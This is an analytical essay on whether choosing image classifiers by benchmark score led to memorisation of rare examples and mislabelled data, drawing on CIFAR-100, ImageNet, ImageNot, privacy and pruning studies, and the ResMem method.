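Developers who choose models by benchmark score may end up with models that memorise, even if nobody intends this. Feldman and Zhang offer this as the reason why networks memorise seemingly useless labels. Their argument has four steps:

1. Developers try many architectures and training settings, and keep the ones with the highest test accuracy.
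2. Image benchmarks contain many rare subpopulations, and most of their labels are correct.
3. On such data, a method that fits singletons scores higher than an otherwise equal method that does not.
4. The methods that survive therefore fit singletons. Because they cannot tell atypical examples from outliers, they also fit outliers and many wrong labels.

Good evidence supports the first step. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of benchmark scores, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) note that developers adopted dropout and batch normalisation, two standard training techniques, because they improved results on ImageNet. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems writes in an essay on benchmarks that developers often looked for promising architectures on CIFAR-10, then scaled them up to ImageNet. He cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10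 results, each of which involved many more test runs.

The low rates of label error and the CIFAR-100 retraining experiment support the second and third steps. The fourth step is an inference. Feldman and Zhang changed the data but kept the training method fixed, so they showed that memorising improves test accuracy on CIFAR-100, but not that developers had rejected other methods for memorising too little.

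### Did selection cause the memorisation?

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, complicates the argument. Becker and colleagues found that dropout, weight decay and label smoothing all reduced memorisation on CIFAR-100 by their random-label measure. Yet developers adopted dropout because it raised scores. Selecting models by score favours any technique that raises it, which sometimes means one that makes memorising harder.

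More accurate networks also tend to have lower memorisation scores. If the six networks that Barz and Denzler tested on CIFAR-100 all fitted their training sets completely, Feldman's lemma implies average scores of about 0.28 for the least accurate and 0.17 for the most accurate. Competition for accuracy produces networks that can predict more of the training labels from the other images. The selection argument can explain only why developers' networks still fit the labels that can't be predicted this way.

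A simpler explanation is that large networks memorise by default. Feldman notes that models with far more adjustable weights than training examples can readily fit every label. Training rewards correct answers on the training set, so a large network that trains for long enough will memorise them. Developers may have chosen large networks for some other reason, such as better general features, and got memorisation as a side effect.

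Benign overfitting, the finding that fitting noise can do little harm, is another possible explanation. Feldman and Zhang object that if fitting noise is merely harmless, developers have no reason to prefer it. This is a good objection to benign overfitting alone, but it is weaker if memorising is also easy, because developers would then need a reason to prevent it.

Removing memorised images that made up about 2% of the CIFAR-100 training set lowered test accuracy by 2.54 points, so memorising them was useful and not merely easy and harmless. The evidence on ImageNet is mixed, because Becker and colleagues' penalty on memorisation raised a vision transformer's accuracy. Choosing models by benchmark score could therefore have favoured memorisation, at least on CIFAR-100, but networks might have memorised just as much without that selection.

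Feldman points out that random forests and AdaBoost, which combine many simple classifiers, often reach their best test accuracy while fitting the training data perfectly. Both methods are older than ImageNet and CIFAR, so designing models to score well on those two benchmarks cannot explain this. But earlier benchmarks could still have influenced the methods' design. According to Hardt's essay, benchmarks had already become popular in machine learning in the late 1980s, before either method existed.

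#### Repeating the competition on different data

One could test the selection argument by repeating the history of model design on a benchmark with noisier labels. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) did something close to this in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset of 1,000 classes, none shared with ImageNet, with 1,000 images per class. A program chose the images from a huge web collection by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions of the classes, and nobody checked the labels.

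They then trained nine architectures from scratch, from AlexNet to recent designs such as vision transformers, giving each the same tuning budget. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the architectures ranked in the same order. If ImageNet's cleaner labels had favoured architectures that memorise, noisier labels should have changed the order. So differences in memorisation probably did not decide the ranking.

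This test weakens the selection argument but does not refute it. All nine architectures had already succeeded on ImageNet, so the comparison left out the designs that developers had discarded. Salaudeen and Hardt also adjusted some training settings to the new data, and how much a network memorises may depend more on those settings than on its architecture. A stronger test would include discarded designs, measure how much each design memorises, and vary the share of wrong labels.

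### What does a lead of 2.5 points mean?

Suppose two competing designs, A and B, had the accuracies from the CIFAR-100 retraining experiment, 76.06% and 73.52%. Of A's 2.54-point lead, 2.38 points would come from just 888 of the 10,000 test images, and the two designs would be almost equally accurate on the other 9,112. Someone reading a leaderboard might mistake this lead for a general advantage in recognising images.

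A lead of this size matters on CIFAR-100, where the best four of Barz and Denzler's six networks were within 1.9 points of each other. However, Feldman and Zhang compared one design trained on two versions of the data, so their figures show what a lead could consist of, but leads between real designs may have a different make-up.

In practical use, A's lead would depend on how many images resemble a memorised training image as closely as those 888 do. The table assumes that A's lead stays at 26.76 points on such images and 0.18 points on all others.

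| Share of images that resemble a memorised one | A's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 points |
| 2% | 0.7 points |
| 8.88%, as in the CIFAR-100 test set | 2.5 points |
| 20% | 5.5 points |

For some users, the benchmark lead would carry over to practical use. A wildlife survey might train a network on last year's camera photographs and use it on this year's. The same rare animals will turn up again, and a network that can recognise one after a single example is more useful than one that can't. If the survey exists to find rare animals, average accuracy understates this advantage.

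For others it would be misleading. If near-duplicates account for half of the benefit on the 888 images, A's lead without them is only about 1.35 points. The rare animals in a survey on another continent would be different, so the memorised ones would seldom help. An organisation that adopts design A usually retrains it on its own data, where the labels may be much less reliable than CIFAR-100's. Fitting every label then helps less and can do harm. The stable ranking on ImageNot gives some reassurance about retraining, at least for the choice of architecture.

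Wrong labels in the test set can also put one network ahead of another. If annotators make the same mistakes in the training and test sets, a network that learns those mistakes scores higher by repeating them. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared scores on the original labels with scores on reassessed ones, and found that some of the apparent progress came from fitting quirks of the labelling process. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, Northcutt and colleagues varied the share of mislabelled test images to see when rankings would change. In one of their examples, NASNet beats the smaller ResNet-18 on the original labels but loses to it on corrected ones. At the actual error rates of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, however, correcting the labels did not change the rankings.

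### Which conclusions does a score support?

Freiesleben and Zezulka (accepted August 2026) treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument, like an intelligence test. A score supports a conclusion only when combined with further assumptions, and broader conclusions need more assumptions. The last column of the table applies their scheme to memorisation.

| Conclusion | Main assumptions | Problem that memorisation can cause |
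|---|---|---|
| The model will be about as accurate on new images from the same source | The test images are independent of the model, come from the same distribution, and are numerous enough | Near-duplicates of training images break the independence |
| The model will do as well on other benchmarks | Results are stable across datasets and ways of scoring | Other datasets have different rare subpopulations |
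| The model is good at image classification in general | The benchmark represents the whole task | The rare kinds of image in one collection may be a poor sample of those in the world |
| People should use this model for a given purpose | The score reflects usefulness, and the choice is fair to different groups | Average accuracy can hide large losses on rare groups |

Model rankings carry over to new test sets much better than scores do. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original collection methods. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but the ranking of models stayed largely the same, and leads on the old test sets grew on the new ones. If the best models had owed their leads mainly to accidental matches in the old test images, those leads should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues think accuracy fell because the new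 images were slightly harder.

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is a sound basis for ranking models but a poor one for predicting their accuracy on other data. However, Salaudeen and Hardt mention earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues in which the rankings did not fully hold on some smaller, older datasets when networks were trained on them from scratch. Benchmark scores also show which model is better more reliably than by how much, since the differences between models narrowed when experts allowed several correct labels per image.

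In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a book on why benchmarks work, Hardt (2025) accepts criticisms of benchmarks, including that researchers can end up building models that exploit artefacts in the data. But he argues that benchmarks have driven real progress and that rankings are their main scientific product. This defence is incomplete for memorisation because most of the ranked models fit their training sets almost completely, so a stable order among them does not show where a model that memorised much less would rank.

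### Who loses accuracy when memorisation is limited?

If memorising helps mainly on rare subpopulations, limiting it should reduce accuracy most there. Feldman and Zhang drew this conclusion in 2020 for private training and for compression, which makes a trained network smaller or less precise so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Measurements mostly show that accuracy falls more for some subpopulations than others, but it is less clear whether memorisation is the reason.

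#### Private training

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) reduced the number of 8s in MNIST's training set from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on 8s and 99% on 2s. Private training with DP-SGD, at ε = 6.23, reached 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s.

They traced the loss to both parts of DP-SGD, the limit on each example's effect and the random noise. Early in training, the gradients for 8s were about four times as large as those for the other digits, so the limit reduced them more. The noise also matters more for a digit that appears only two or three times in a batch of 256 images. With the limit but no noise, accuracy on 8s was still 93%.

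The effect is common but not universal. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained networks to classify photographs of plants and animals, private training did much worse on most of the smaller classes but well on reptiles, which were also fairly rare. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one case in which accuracy fell by 7 points on well-represented classes and 68 points on an underrepresented one. On two census datasets, though, the minority did not always lose more. *Taming the Triangle* (2023), a survey, describes a smaller disparity at similar privacy levels with PATE, a method in which many models trained on separate parts of the data vote on labels for a new model. The size of the disparity therefore depends partly on the training method.

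Feldman and Zhang cite the 2019 results as a known example of their prediction, but the results match it only loosely. A network with 500 examples of the digit 8 does not need to memorise any particular one. The experiment shows that DP-SGD learns small classes badly, which is different from losing the benefit of singletons. Li and colleagues similarly complain that most research on trustworthy machine learning looks at imbalance between classes and neglects atypical examples within a class. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested something closer to Feldman's theory by comparing typical and atypical images of the same classes, though they used a proxy to identify the atypical ones.

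#### Compression

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA's celebrity portraits, then pruned them by removing the weights that seemed least important. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the rate at which the networks wrongly labelled men as blond rose by 49.54% in relative terms, compared with 6.32% for everyone else.

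Those percentages are relative to very different starting points. Converting them to actual error rates gives a more complicated picture:

| | Men | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Blond members of the group, as a share of the training set | 0.85% | 14% |
| Non-blond people labelled blond, before and after pruning | 0.93% → 1.39% | 4.12% → 4.38% |
| Blond people labelled non-blond, before and after pruning | 62.7% → 67.9% | 19.1% → 26.8% |
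| All errors, before and after pruning | 2.37% → 2.95% | 7.15% → 8.91% |

The rare subpopulation in this dataset is blond men. Pruning increased the share of them that the networks missed by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 points for other blond people. The original networks already missed most blond men, so there was less accuracy to lose. The results show that a small change in overall accuracy can hide larger changes within groups, but not that the rarest group always loses the most accuracy.

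Another check by Hooker and colleagues fits the theory better. They looked for the images whose predicted labels changed most between 30 ordinary networks and 30 compressed ones, and found that underrepresented attributes were unusually common in those images.

*Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) extends the finding to medicine. Pruning networks for medical images harmed the recognition of rare diseases most, across all the datasets, architectures and pruning methods it covered. The paper's explanation is that networks develop redundant features for common diseases and have fewer to spare for rare ones. Methods that use gradients to decide which weights to keep, especially SNIP, preserved accuracy on individual diseases much better than removing the smallest weights or random ones. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*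 (2026) describes earlier studies in which compressing language models had mixed effects on social bias, sometimes in opposite directions for different groups. Bias scores don't measure accuracy on rare inputs, so these studies are only indirect evidence about Feldman and Zhang's prediction.

These studies compared accuracy or bias between groups but did not measure memorisation scores. One could test the proposed cause by compressing a CIFAR-100 network and checking whether it loses more accuracy on the 888 test images in high-influence pairs than on equally difficult images outside them. Even without that test, a developer who plans to compress a model or train it with differential privacy has good reason to check accuracy on small groups separately.

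### Adding a separate memory

If memorising is useful, a developer could provide it directly instead of relying on a large network to do it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ResMem*, added a lookup table to small networks. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small network in the usual way.
2. For every training image, store the network's features and its remaining error, which is the difference between the correct label and the probabilities the network gave to each class.
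3. For a new image, find the 53 training images with the most similar features, average their stored errors with more weight on the closest ones, and add the result to the network's own prediction.

On CIFAR-100, adding the memory raised the accuracy of a very small network, ResNet-8, from 56.46% to 59.66%. In five repeated runs, the average rose from 56.5% to 59%. The memory corrected 5.89% of the test predictions and made 2.70% wrong that had been right. Many of the corrections were fine distinctions, such as changing "poppy" to "rose". The lookup increased the processing time per image from 15.9 to 20.7 milliseconds, still less than the 26.2 milliseconds of the next larger network. The stored features took up 15 megabytes.

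The accuracy of a language model called T5-small at predicting the next word or word fragment rose almost as much, from 38.01% to 40.87%. T5-large gained only 0.8 points, possibly because it had less left to correct.

ResMem shows that explicit memory can replace some network size, but it does not cleanly test the long tail theory. Yang and colleagues do not report whether the corrected images were rare, and averaging over 53 neighbours is different from learning from a singleton. A lookup of similar training images should also benefit greatly from CIFAR-100's near-duplicates. Running ResMem on the de-duplicated ciFAIR-100 would show how much of the gain remains.

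A separate memory makes a benchmark score easier to interpret because developers can switch the memory off and measure how much accuracy it contributes. They can't do this with labels stored in a network's ordinary weights.

### Changing the test

Developers can also keep the network as it is and change how they score it. Researchers have tried de-duplicated test sets, such as ciFAIR, and new ones, such as the recreated CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. Models scored lower on both kinds, but their rankings mostly stayed the same. These test sets are useful for estimating accuracy, but they do little to distinguish models that memorise from models that don't, because nearly all the models compared memorise.

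Scoring the influenced test images separately would be more informative than a single benchmark score. Feldman and Zhang did this for 888 such images, but with only one architecture. Developers could use their published influence estimates to compare any two designs in the same way, without additional training. A lead concentrated on the 888 images would suggest better use of single examples or near-duplicates, while a lead spread evenly over the test set would suggest better general features. The list comes from ResNet-50, so it would suit similar networks best, and it would need filtering for near-duplicates.

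Researchers have only partly tested how added label noise affects the ranking of designs. Becker and colleagues added wrong labels to ImageNet's training set to test their penalty, not to rank designs. Northcutt and colleagues varied the noise in test labels, and ImageNot has noisy labels throughout. Ranking the same designs at several levels of training noise would show developers when a benchmark with clean labels is a poor guide to their own data. Under Feldman's analysis, the advantage of fitting singletons should shrink steadily as the noise increases.

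### Do ImageNet and CIFAR still steer model design?

Image benchmarks have much less influence on the largest models than they did in 2020. Hardt's essay says the success of transformers on text ended the ImageNet era. Developers now train large models on enormous amounts of web data and compare them on many tasks at once. Outsiders often don't know what data a model was trained on, so a high score may reflect better preparation for the test. Hardt suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. He also warns that rankings that combine many tasks are less stable than ImageNet's were, because adding a weak model can change the order at the top.

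The selection argument does not transfer directly to large language models. It starts from networks that fit nearly all their training labels, but Yang and colleagues noted in 2023 that these models may see each of their trillions of training examples at most once, which can make a complete fit infeasible.

CIFAR and ImageNet remain common in research on training methods. Becker and colleagues used both in July 2026 to judge whether limiting memorisation is a good idea, and much of the 2026 work on private training reports CIFAR-10 accuracy. In this research, methods that give up accuracy on rare images to protect privacy or save computing still get lower scores, while exploiting CIFAR-100's near-duplicates raises a method's score.
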